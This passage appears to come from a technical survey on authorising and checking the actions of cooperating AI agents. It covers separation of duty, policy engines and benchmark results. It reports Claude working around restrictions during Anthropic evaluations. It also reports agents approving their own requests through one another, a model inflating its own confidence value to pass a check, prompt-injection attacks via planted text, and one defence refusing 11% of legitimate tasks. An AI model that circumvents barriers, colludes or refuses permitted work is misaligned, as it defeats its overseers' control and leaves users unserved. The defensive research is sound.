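Even with zero failures in 128 executions, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence) if the executions were independent. Each handoff appeared twice, so the executions were not fully independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

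### Where written rules help

Written instructions can cover situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose agent A finds a customer's medical details in an approved record, or gets an automatic reply saying that Alice has left the partner company. A check that compares the address with the directory would pass in both cases. An agent told to "share only what Alice needs for her work" has a reason to leave out the medical details and to ask the manager about the reply. Nobody could write a precise rule for every such case in advance. Qi and colleagues similarly concede that open-ended research and brainstorming may go better with the model in charge of control flow.

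Srinivasan and colleagues provide some experimental support. They compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but doing both was impossible. In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation.

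Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running Mythos Preview than for a single agent running the same model, although there was almost no gap with Sonnet 4.6. Coders on teams tended to stay within their own modules and were less likely to test the whole program. When they found a harmful result, they were also less likely to fix it.

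The researchers tried several changes, all made through instructions. In one, they told the manager to appoint a coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to modify any file. In another, they told the manager to write a safety specification and share it with everyone. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points. In one task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught. In the other, it is the share of recommended articles free of misinformation.

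| Change | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Both | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Combining the two measures was the most reliable approach, and either one alone gave uneven results. Wording and assignment both mattered. On the sepsis task, neither telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety nor telling them to report concerns to the manager closed the gap. Reviews and group chats were also unreliable.

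The lead and the specification seem to work differently. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding and fixing problems statistically accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the specification's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification makes agents more cautious in their own modules. On the recommender task, differences in testing, finding and fixing problems explained much less.

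Every coder already had tools for editing files in the shared workspace, so appointing one as lead changed what that coder treated as part of its job without giving it any new technical ability. This suggests that role descriptions can restrain agents quite strongly, sometimes more than the developer wants. However, the remedy conflicts with the usual principle of least privilege, because a lead who may edit any file needs broad access.

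The experiment covered only Claude models and measured how agents balanced two goals, not whether they broke an explicit permission. Still, it gives a reason to put the manager's conditions in writing for both agents and to make B responsible for the whole disclosure. If B's role is only to "check the draft", B may notice customers from outside the approved set but leave the matter to A.

### When the agent meets an obstacle

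An agent may not follow even a good instruction if doing so prevents it from finishing its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites and systems that its developers hadn't intended. According to a Korean-language summary on the PyTorch user forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), most of these cases showed what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

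Some of the restrictions in these cases were technical barriers rather than instructions in a prompt, so the cases don't measure how often Claude disobeys a written rule. But they show that a model may try to get around a barrier when a person would take it as a sign to stop. Suppose the mail service rejects the sales report because the attachment is too large. Agent A could upload the report to a public file-sharing site and email Alice the link. Even if it emailed only Alice, and only after B approved, anyone who found the page could see the customer data.

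The Korean summary adds that Anthropic thinks stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. But users give models ambiguous tasks every day, so Anthropic combines training with other defences, including classifiers, separate models that screen for unwanted behaviour. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, a restriction that didn't depend on how Claude interpreted its instructions.

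## Deciding which agent may perform which step

The instruction "do not review your own draft" works only if the agent follows it. An orchestration system can enforce this rule outside the model by recording who may perform each step and refusing any assignment that violates it. Business-process researchers have studied this problem since the 1990s as workflow authorization, and their definitions also work for agents.

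### Permitted principals and rules across steps

A workflow authorization policy specifies, for each step s, the set P(s) of principals that may perform it, along with constraints that link steps to each other. The two most common constraints are separation of duty, which requires different principals for two steps, and binding of duty, which requires the same principal for both. In the sales report, binding retrieval to drafting would keep the raw records away from an agent that only needs to send the finished report.

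*The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) represents a plan as a function π: S → U, which assigns each step in the set S to a principal in the set U. A plan is valid if it satisfies every constraint and assigns each step s to a principal in P(s), the set of principals authorized to perform s. The workflow satisfiability problem is to decide whether a valid plan exists.

### Two valid plans out of eight

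Until now, agent A has drafted the sales report and agent B has reviewed it. Suppose the company now allows only A to review, while either agent may retrieve, draft or send. The agent that reviews the report still may not draft it, and may not send it either. With two choices for each of three steps and one for the review, the permissions alone allow eight plans. Each row below covers two of them, because either agent can retrieve the records.

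| Draft | Review | Send | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A reviews its own draft and sends the report it reviewed |
| A | A | B | A reviews its own draft |
| B | A | A | A sends the report it reviewed |
| B | A | B | Valid |

Only two plans are valid. If the company also bound retrieval to drafting, B would have to do everything except the review.

Suppose a router assigns the steps one at a time and gives the drafting to A. A has permission to draft, so this breaks no rule, but the job can no longer finish because A is the only permitted reviewer and can't review its own draft. The problem shows up only at the review, after A has read the customer records and written the report. If the router picked the drafter by coin toss and checked each choice only against earlier steps, half of the runs would get stuck.

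To avoid this, the system has to check that the remaining steps can still be completed, and only then confirm an assignment. Dos Santos and Ranise describe several monitors that do this during a run, and an earlier one that checks only the steps already taken. The router can still be a language model that proposes an agent for each step, as long as a monitor rejects proposals that would lead to a dead end.

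Without such a monitor, an administrator has to cancel the stuck run or grant an extra permission. When a deadline is close, the easiest fix is to let A review its own work.

If a third agent rewrites the report after the first review, the designer has to decide whether the next reviewer must differ from both writers or only from the latest. Some workflow systems let designers set release points, after which the system ignores who did an earlier task. A release point makes sense if the new draft completely replaces the old one, but not if it still contains the first writer's text.

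### How hard it is to find a valid plan

A person can check eight plans by hand, but with 20 steps and 50 principals there are up to 50²⁰ plans, or about 10³⁴. Deciding whether a valid plan exists is NP-complete, which means a proposed plan is easy to check but no known method finds a valid one quickly in every case as the problem grows.

*Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2013) explains that finding a valid assignment of principals to steps is hard even when the only constraints are separation of duty, which requires different principals for certain pairs of steps. It cites a proof by Wang and Li. The problem is like colouring a map so that no neighbouring countries match, where steps are countries, principals are colours, and two steps share a border if they need different principals. Map colouring is a well-known hard problem when any two countries may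 share a border.

Fortunately, workflows usually have few steps, often far fewer than there are principals. For many kinds of constraint, the running time has the form

f(k) · nᵈ,

where k is the number of steps, n is the size of the whole problem and d is a fixed number. The function f can grow very fast, but the time grows only moderately as the company adds principals. Computer scientists call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable.

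This works for separation and binding of duty, and more generally for user-independent constraints, which don't depend on who the principals are. Such constraints can require two different agents for a pair of steps, but they can't require agent A to do one of them. With user-independent constraints, a program can first consider which steps share a principal and only then look for permitted principals. There are 15 ways to group the four steps of the sales report by shared agent. Seven of them give the review to a different agent from drafting and sending. Only two of those seven need no more than two agents, and they are the two valid plans in the example.

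The result also holds for class-independent constraints, which concern groups of principals, according to *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (2015). A typical example requires two steps to go to people in different departments. With arbitrary constraints, such as a separate list of acceptable reviewers for every drafter, having few steps probably doesn't make the problem easy enough to solve.

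For a fixed workflow like the sales report, the difficulty is mostly theoretical. It matters more when an agent chooses its steps as it goes, because these methods need a list of the steps, or at least of the possible branches, in advance to guarantee that a job will finish under the system's rules.

### Losing an agent

The example needs both agents, because only A can review and only B can draft a report that A may review. Letting B review as well wouldn't help, because the rule requires two agents and losing either one leaves only one.

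A workflow is resilient if it can still finish when some principals are missing. Dos Santos and Ranise distinguish three levels. In static resiliency, principals may drop out only before the run starts. In decremental resiliency, they may also drop out during the run, but they don't return. In dynamic resiliency, they may come and go. An agent may drop out because a model service fails or an administrator suspends a credential.

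If the company adds agent C, which may only review, the workflow gains static resiliency against losing any one agent. If A or B is missing, the other drafts and sends while C reviews. If C is missing, the original plans still work.

Losing an agent during the run is harder to handle. Suppose B drafts a report, A reviews it, and B then fails. A can't send a report it has reviewed, and C has no permission to send, so the run can't finish. If C had reviewed the draft, A could have sent it. Resiliency therefore depends on the router's choices as well as on the permissions, and the router can improve it by assigning reviews to C whenever C is available.

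### What makes two agents different principals

All of this works only if the system can tell principals apart. That is simple for employees but harder for agents, because a developer can start ten copies of an agent in a second.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) defines principals as independent holders of credentials, who need not match agents one-to-one. For each protected action, a policy lists the sets of principals whose joint signatures authorise it. The company could require both A and B to sign before the mail service sends the report. But if one program holds both signing keys, the two signatures may represent only one decision.

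Adding an agent may also add no check. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest group of principals that could together produce a given outcome, such as deleting a file outside the project. They examined 599 outcomes in 13 configurations of three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI.

In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes required both the agent and the user. "Full Access" mode raised the number of achievable outcomes only slightly, to 599, but the agent could achieve all of them without the user.

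Chen, Jing and colleagues distinguish copying authority to another agent from dividing it between agents. When Codex starts a helper agent, the helper inherits the main agent's permissions, so either agent can do alone what only the main agent could do before. In OpenCode, even a helper meant for exploring code can achieve everything the main agent can. Gemini's optional model reviewer, by contrast, has to take part in nearly every action. In the most permissive mode, it raises the average number of principals needed from 1.01 to 1.99. In the sales report example, adding a second agent that can email Alice without the first agent's approval creates another way for an unreviewed report to leave the company.

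These figures describe what specific versions of the products allow, not what usually happens. Every reviewer also counts as a separate principal in them, even if it is careless or closely resembles the agent it reviews.

Some designers split duties between agents so that neither can finish a harmful action alone. In a pattern from *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, one agent builds a program but can't run it, and another runs it but can't change it. This works even if both agents use the same model, because it restricts what each can do rather than relying on their judgement.

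*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) divides a single agent's work among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. On a benchmark of 313 cases, the full system reduced the share of successful attacks from 98.3% with direct execution to 7.7%. However, the last part of that drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from an operating-system sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. The full system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Jing does not address collusion between agents, but cites a warning that agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through one another.

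### Whether a second model makes different mistakes

If A and B run on the same model with separate credentials, they formally satisfy separation of duty. This helps because a thief who steals one credential can't do both jobs, and B may never see the customer's letter that misled A. But B may overlook exactly the mistakes that A tends to make, and if the misleading sentence from the letter ends up in the draft, it may mislead B too.

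Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, treats independence as a measurable property of a pair. Let b(x) be the chance that the drafter makes an error on job x, and t(x) the chance that the reviewer misses it. If the two act independently on any given job, the average chance that an error gets through is

P(escape) = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t).

E denotes an average over jobs. The last term, the covariance, is positive when the same jobs are difficult for both agents. Suppose 10% of reports are hard, and on those the drafter errs 55% of the time and the reviewer misses 55% of errors. On the rest, both figures are 5%. Each agent then fails 10% of the time on average, but 3.25% of reports go out with an error, compared with 1% if the covariance were zero.

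A company can test for this by giving B two sets of faulty drafts, one with A's own errors and one with errors planted independently. In this example, B would miss 32.5% of A's errors and 10% of the planted ones. Ghanem calls the first rate divided by the second, here 3.25, the coincident-failure ratio. A ratio of 1 means A and B fail independently.

Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either, because people working separately also tend to fail on the same cases. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of one program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the 24 versions with any failures failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

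Models from different companies share many errors, so a reviewer that uses a different model may still miss the mistakes of the agent it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. More accurate models may therefore be worse at checking each other than their accuracy suggests.

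Two recent experiments tested the remedy more directly and reached different results. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) built a system in which some model roles propose findings about a claim and an auditor accepts or rejects them. They ran it on 300 claims, first with one Qwen model in every role and then with a Gemma model of similar size as auditor. Among the claims the system decided, 79% of verdicts were correct with the Qwen auditor and 77% with the Gemma auditor. Switching to Gemma also did not make the system's errors more independent of those Qwen made when judging the claims alone.

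In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviews of 30 pieces of code and text containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also couldn't check the records of the same-model reviews against the original output.

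An agent assigned to review work must also be able to tell correct work from incorrect work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten current models by having them judge correct and incorrect versions of the same code. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect versions, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. None was reliable enough to serve as the reviewer, at least with the information it had.

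A different model is probably still worth using if it reviews as well as the first and costs about the same. A company could write this as a class-independent constraint that groups agents by model family and requires the drafter and reviewer to come from different groups. But what the reviewer reads may matter as much as which model it runs on. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a second agent can inherit the first agent's misunderstanding by reading its explanation. The reviewer of the sales report should therefore see the manager's original conditions rather than the drafter's summary of them.

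Ordinary code can take over some of the checking. A program that compares the customers in the report with the approved list isn't prone to the same errors as a language model, but it can't detect whether a paragraph reveals too much.

### When permissions combine

Separating duties can create a different problem when agents combine their permissions. Suppose a support agent may read every customer record but can't email anyone outside the company, while a marketing agent may email outsiders but can't read customer records. If the two can exchange messages, together they can send customer records to anyone, even though nobody granted that power. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately wouldn't reveal this.

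Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before the agents run. The method starts by arranging the company's resources in a tree of divisions, departments and systems. The distance between two actions on different resources is

d = F · 2^−(2D+1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. If the customer records and the mail system have only the whole company in common, D is 0. With a factor of 1.75, the distance is 0.875.

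The next step is to draw a graph of which agents can influence which others. An arrow can run from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if they can message each other. In either case, the arrow is drawn only if the distance between their relevant actions is at least θ, a threshold the company has chosen. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. The support agent's effective autonomy therefore includes sending outside email.

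A design passes if it meets three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy may span more than a set distance, someone must have authorised every arrow, and no agents may combine their permissions in any of these ways:

- **Authorization composition:** one agent can influence another and also approve its access.
- **Decision manipulation:** an agent can influence the agent that approves its access.
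- **Cross-domain exposure:** connected agents reach two areas that the company wants to keep apart, such as customer records and outside email.

If the design fails, the company changes the permissions, the workflow or the thresholds and runs the analysis again.

Decision manipulation is a useful category, but it also covers ordinary reviews. In the sales report, B writes the draft that A reads, and A's approval lets B send it. If their resources are far enough apart, the method flags this pair even though the company set up the review as a safeguard.

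The method can also miss real leaks. Suppose the support and marketing agents can't exchange messages but share a folder, the only resource that support can write to and the only one that marketing can read. For shared resources, the formula compares only what the first agent can write with what the second can read. Here both are the shared folder, so the distance is zero and no arrow appears at any threshold above zero. But support could copy customer records into the folder, and marketing could email them out. Even when agents can message each other, a high threshold misses dangerous combinations within one department, because its resources are close together in the tree.

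Parisel supports the theory with mathematical proofs and an invented company with ten agents. The proofs show, for example, that lowering the threshold never removes a combination the method has already flagged. In the example company, both agents in one pair stay within the limit for individual agents, but the pair still fails for decision manipulation, so checking each agent separately would miss the problem. Neither the proofs nor the example shows how many real problems the method would find in a working company, or how many false alarms it would raise.

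## Checking each tool call against a policy

Dividing the steps between agents doesn't control how each agent uses its tools. In the original version of the sales report, agent A is the right agent to send the email, but it can still address it to Bob. To catch this, a developer has to add a check that reads the model's call before it reaches the mail tool.

### From a proposed call to a decision

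Suppose B has approved the draft, and A's model responds with a call to `send_email` that names Alice and attaches the report. Nothing has left the company yet, because the model has only produced text. A component outside the model intercepts the call and gathers the tool's name, the arguments, the principal making the request and the relevant context, such as the record of B's approval. It checks these facts against the company's rules. If the result is "allow", the mail tool runs. If it is "ask", the call waits for a person to decide. If it is "deny", the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives an error message.

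Security engineers divide this job between a policy decision point, which evaluates the rules, and a policy enforcement point, which holds the call and enforces the decision. One decision point can serve many enforcement points, so a company can keep the rules for a dozen tools in one place. Any action that doesn't pass through an enforcement point goes unchecked.

Common agent frameworks don't include such a check by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can see, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are authorised. LangGraph's standard code looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. An attacker's account number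 would pass that check because it has the right form. The result is a confused deputy, a program with genuine authority that somebody else tricks into misusing it.

Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it against a mock payment system. A control called ScopeGate refused the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list. ScopeGate allows a call only if the policy lists the tool, restricted arguments have approved values, any payment is within a ceiling, and operations that need protection against repeats carry an identifier. It also refuses the call if the check itself hits an error.

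The approved values have to come from outside the model. If the model could add addresses to the list of permitted recipients, a sentence in a customer's letter that corrupted the tool call could also corrupt the list. Mellafe Zuvic therefore rules out any policy element derived from model output, even indirectly.

In tests, ScopeGate refused all 48 disguised or malformed calls, and all 29 unauthorised attempts by an attacking model that could read the reason for each refusal. Ordinary code is predictable but can still contain mistakes, and an earlier version had let one kind of payment through. The payment's amount was "not a number", a special value for which ordinary comparisons are false, so the test for "more than the ceiling" never triggered.

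How often the check has to block a dangerous call depends on the model. In a related test of 27 models, the attacker presented a dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task. The cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average, and the flagship models 19%.

### Layers of rules and their order

A company may have general rules, extra limits for one job and default settings for each tool, and these can give different answers. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe software for running agents that makes the layers explicit. Its decision function is

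D: T × A × Σ × P → {allow, prompt, deny}

T is the set of tools, A the set of possible arguments, Σ the state of the run and P the policy in force. "Prompt" means asking a person. The principal is not a separate input, so a rule about who is making the call must rely on information in Σ. Each rule has tests on the tool's name, the arguments and the state, and an outcome that applies if the call passes all three.

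Agentao goes through the layers in this order and stops at the first answer:

1. Deny the call if it fails a built-in safety check.
2. Deny it if the run is in read-only mode and the tool can change something.
3. Deny it if any prohibition written for this particular run matches.
4. Otherwise, apply the first matching rule from the host, the application in which the agent runs.
5. Otherwise, apply the first matching rule from the permission mode, a preset such as "workspace-write".
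6. If nothing has matched, prompt when the tool is marked as needing confirmation, and allow the call when it isn't.

The order in which rules are checked can change the outcome. Suppose Bob works at the same partner company as Alice, and the host's rules allow email to that company and, further down, deny email to Bob. The allow rule matches first, so Bob gets the report. If the developer instead writes the ban on Bob as a prohibition for this run, it applies before the host's rules and Bob doesn't get the report.

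At the last step, Agentao rejects unknown tools but allows a known tool that no rule mentions, unless somebody has marked it for confirmation. This is more lenient than Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which would require denying that tool.

One of Jin and colleagues' examples has a different weakness. The system refuses to let an agent send a reply to a customer if the agent's confidence is below 0.9. The host sets this threshold, but the model fills in the confidence as one of the call's arguments, so it can get permission by writing a higher number. Jin and colleagues report no measurements of how well Agentao works.

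Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, avoid the problem of rule order by applying the most restrictive result. Every call is denied by default. Only the data's owner can write a rule that makes a call eligible to run, and the person who builds an agent can add restrictions but never remove the owner's. The paper proves that, under stated conditions, the order in which rules match doesn't affect the outcome. This seems better when different people write the layers of rules, because nobody has to know where the other rules sit in a list.

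### A rule for the sending step in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon. This rule covers the sending step:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"A",
  action == Action::"sendEmail",
  resource == Report::"sales"
)
when {
  context.recipients == ["alice@partner.example"] &&
  context.contentHash == resource.approvedHash
};
```

The part in brackets sets who may do what to which resource. The `when` part also requires that Alice be the only recipient and that the report be the version B approved. To check the version, the system stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, when B approves the draft. The enforcement point then computes the hash of the file A is trying to send and compares it with the stored one.

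| | Report to Alice | Report to Alice and Bob | Report to Alice, edited after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal, action and resource | match | match | match |
| Recipients | match | don't match | match |
| Hash | matches | matches | doesn't match |
| Decision | allow | deny | deny |

Cedar denies a request unless a `permit` rule matches, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides all permits. The rule above therefore doesn't need a second rule that mentions Bob. But if the developer had written `context.recipients.contains("alice@partner.example")`, Cedar would have allowed the email to both of them, because Alice is among the recipients.

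Before B approves anything, the report has no `approvedHash`, so the comparison causes an error. Cedar skips any rule that causes an error, so no permit applies and Cedar denies the request. But it skips `forbid` rules in the same way, so a missing field can stop a prohibition from being enforced.

The rule works only if the facts it receives are accurate. If any step could write to `approvedHash`, as any LangGraph node can write to any channel of shared state, A could approve its own edits. The rule also doesn't enforce the limit of one email, which requires a record of earlier calls. Nor does it check whether the report contains data about customers outside the approved set, which requires labels on the data.

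The policy language Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny". Millstone and colleagues use it for that decision and add annotations to hold a call or change its contents. Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, can return any value a developer chooses, including "ask", but the developer has to make denial the default.

### Rules that tighten during a run

A fixed rule works when the manager knows Alice's address in advance. If A has to look it up, the company needs either a looser rule at the start or a way to change the rule later. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that allows changes but treats tightening and loosening differently.

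A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as `to` being equal to a given address. Progent tests the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. These checks don't use a language model. However, a language model drafts the first version of the policy from the user's request, which Shi and colleagues assume is honest, and proposes updates as the agent learns more.

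In the sales report, the first policy might let A read the company directory and email anyone at the partner company. Once the directory returns Alice's address, the model proposes limiting email to that address. Write A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows, and P′ for the proposed policy. Progent applies the update automatically if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, if the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. If a customer's letter later persuades the model to propose adding an outside address, the solver detects a widening, and the update needs approval. As an extra precaution, one model call decides whether an update is needed at all before any model sees the latest tool result.

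Narrowing a policy can still cause harm. Under the first policy, text in a customer's letter could lead the model to allow email only to Bob, instead of Alice. The solver would accept this update because the old policy already allowed email to Bob. The update gives an attacker no new permission, but it blocks the legitimate email and still allows the wrong one.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which also wrote the policies.

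| Set-up | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every widening approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every widening | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which the model wrote before seeing any untrusted text. Automatic approval was meant to represent the worst case, a user who agrees to everything, and it still beat a fixed policy. Only 6% of updates widened the policy. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools, and hand-written policies stopped them all.

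A policy blocks fewer additional attacks when the model already resists most of them. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% succeeded with it.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because text planted in tool results may cause an update that relaxes the rules. The criticism appears to describe an earlier version, before the solver check. It still applies to anyone who approves every widening, since the solver can detect a widening but not determine whether it is justified. Progent also doesn't cover text that the agent writes without misusing a tool. If a customer's letter persuades A to put a false figure in the report, the email to Alice still satisfies every rule.

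Progent and Agentao also give agents different instructions after refusing a tool call. Progent's default message is to try other tools or arguments and continue the task, while Agentao's is not to pursue the denied action by other means. Progent's advice is useful when A has only mistyped an address, but Agentao's message is the safer default for an agent that tends to work around restrictions, as Claude did in the cases Anthropic described.

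### Rules that respond to events

AgentSpec, from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, covers more than tool calls. Each rule has a trigger (an event), a check (one or more conditions) and an enforcement (what to do if all the conditions hold). A rule for the sales report could look like this:

```
rule @inspect_recipient
trigger SendEmail
check
  !is_directory_address
enforce
  user_inspection
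end
```

Before an agent sends an email, AgentSpec runs `is_directory_address`, a Python function the developer wrote, to check whether the address is in the company directory. If it isn't, the user decides whether to proceed. AgentSpec can instead stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider its plan. Reconsideration gives no firm guarantee, because the decision again depends on a language model.

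A change in the surroundings can also trigger a rule, as when rain starts and a self-driving car has to slow down. AgentSpec rules describe what to interrupt, and anything that no rule covers goes ahead. Progent instead blocks any tool call that its policy doesn't allow, following the principle of fail-safe defaults.

Wang and colleagues first tested rules they had written by hand. They gave a coding agent 750 risky requests in 25 categories, and it tried to run 422 programs. The 58 programs in two of the categories didn't contain the requested fault. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91%. Human reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one warning in six was unnecessary.

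In a simulated household, an agent carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions without AgentSpec, depending on the type of hazard, and none with it. In eight driving scenarios, every run with AgentSpec obeyed the traffic rules. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so these good results apply to known dangers.

Other failures are harder to express as rules. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) uses AgentSpec for comparison, with three default rules that check for file deletion, outgoing web requests that leak data, and access to system files. The study's target failures include agents that drift from their role or rewrite their own goal, and an agent can do either without deleting a file. Developers could write more rules, but each would need a condition that a program can test.

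### Where the rules come from

Each way of writing the rules invites a different mistake. Hand-written rules can be precise, like the one in Cedar, but the people who write them forget cases. A company may restrict email but overlook the tool that shares files. The work also grows with the number of jobs. Wang and colleagues needed 25 rules for their coding agent, one per category of risk, and expected new kinds of risk to require more.

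Another approach is to translate companies' existing written policies into rules or code. Zhou and Zhang describe ShieldAgent, which extracts logical rules from policy documents, and GuardAgent, which generates code to check an agent's actions. Both depend on the translation preserving the policy's meaning.

In tests of AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 turn safety requirements into rules, and some of the rules were wrong. For the household agent, 96% of the actions the rules stopped were hazardous, but the rules stopped only 71% of all hazardous actions. A requirement to prevent unsafe results from pouring liquids became a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. The rule against heating unsuitable objects on a stove missed a kettle full of wine. In the driving test, the model applied a speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. A company's rule against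 sharing customer data "without a business need" could go wrong in the same ways, either blocking the report to Alice or catching only emails with "customer data" in the subject line.

#### Deriving rules from the task

A third approach is to write a new policy for each request. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, which gives a language model the user's request and some trusted context, such as email addresses and file names. The model writes limits on each tool, with a short explanation for each, and ordinary code enforces the limits. This model never receives the contents of emails or files, so text planted there can't influence the policy.

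The policy can still allow more than the task requires. In one of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples, Alice asks an agent to answer urgent emails about work. According to the explanation for the sending rule, recipients must be on the list of work contacts, but the rule checks only for the domain work.com. As printed, it would also accept eve@work.com.example.org, because it doesn't require the address to end after "work.com". Conseca relies on an expert, possibly an automated one, to notice when a rule and its explanation differ.

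Conseca keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy, so it has to write the policy without reading the manager's email even if the request is "do what my manager's email asks". Progent lets its model read such text and relies on approval for any change that widens the policy. Conseca's approach suits the sales report, where the manager states the conditions at the start, and Progent's suits jobs where the instructions arrive later.

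MiniScope, from Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, starts from the agent's plan and works out which permissions it needs. It uses the scopes that services such as Gmail already define, each of which permits a fixed group of operations. Several scopes may permit the same operation. In Google Calendar this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope looks for the set of scopes that minimises

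Σ cost(v) · x_v,

where x_v is 1 if the agent gets scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v permits. The chosen set must cover every call in the plan. MiniScope then asks the user for any scopes that the agent doesn't yet have, and afterwards blocks calls outside them.

Calculating permissions with MiniScope worked better than asking a model to choose them. In tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 1.12 times as many operations as MiniScope's, and Qwen 3's permitted 2.19 times as many. Zhu and colleagues also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. Its only advertised function was reading emails, but the extra operations included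 changing and deleting them.

Even the smallest scope can be much wider than the task. A scope for sending email normally covers every recipient, so MiniScope would let A send the report to Bob. Zhu and colleagues say it doesn't protect against such changes within a scope. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) makes this its main criticism of scopes, which the OAuth standard defines, and proposes authorising each operation together with its arguments. On AgentDojo, its system admitted every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call.

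"Smallest" also depends on what one counts. MiniScope's formula gives an operation that lists folders the same weight as one that deletes them, although developers can substitute other weights. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best solution is unique. Two sets of scopes may each be just enough for a plan, with neither contained in the other. One might expose more data and the other permit more changes, and the company should choose between them rather than leave the choice to a solver.

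### Where to put the check

A developer can check tool calls in the agent's own process, at a gateway between agents and tools, or at the tool itself. Mellafe Zuvic argues that the same decision function works in all three places. But the location affects which facts are available to the function and the work needed to install it.

A check that runs inside the agent's process can easily read which step is running and whether B has approved the draft. Progent's library version works this way and also covers tools built into the agent. But every team has to add the check to each of its agents and keep it up to date, and faulty or compromised code in the same process might interfere with it.

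A gateway lets a company apply one policy to many agents. Progent's proxy version needs no changes to the agent's code, because the user only redirects the agent's connections. However, it doesn't cover built-in tools. A gateway also needs a reliable way to identify the calling agent. If an agent could state its identity in the tool call's arguments, it could claim to be another agent.

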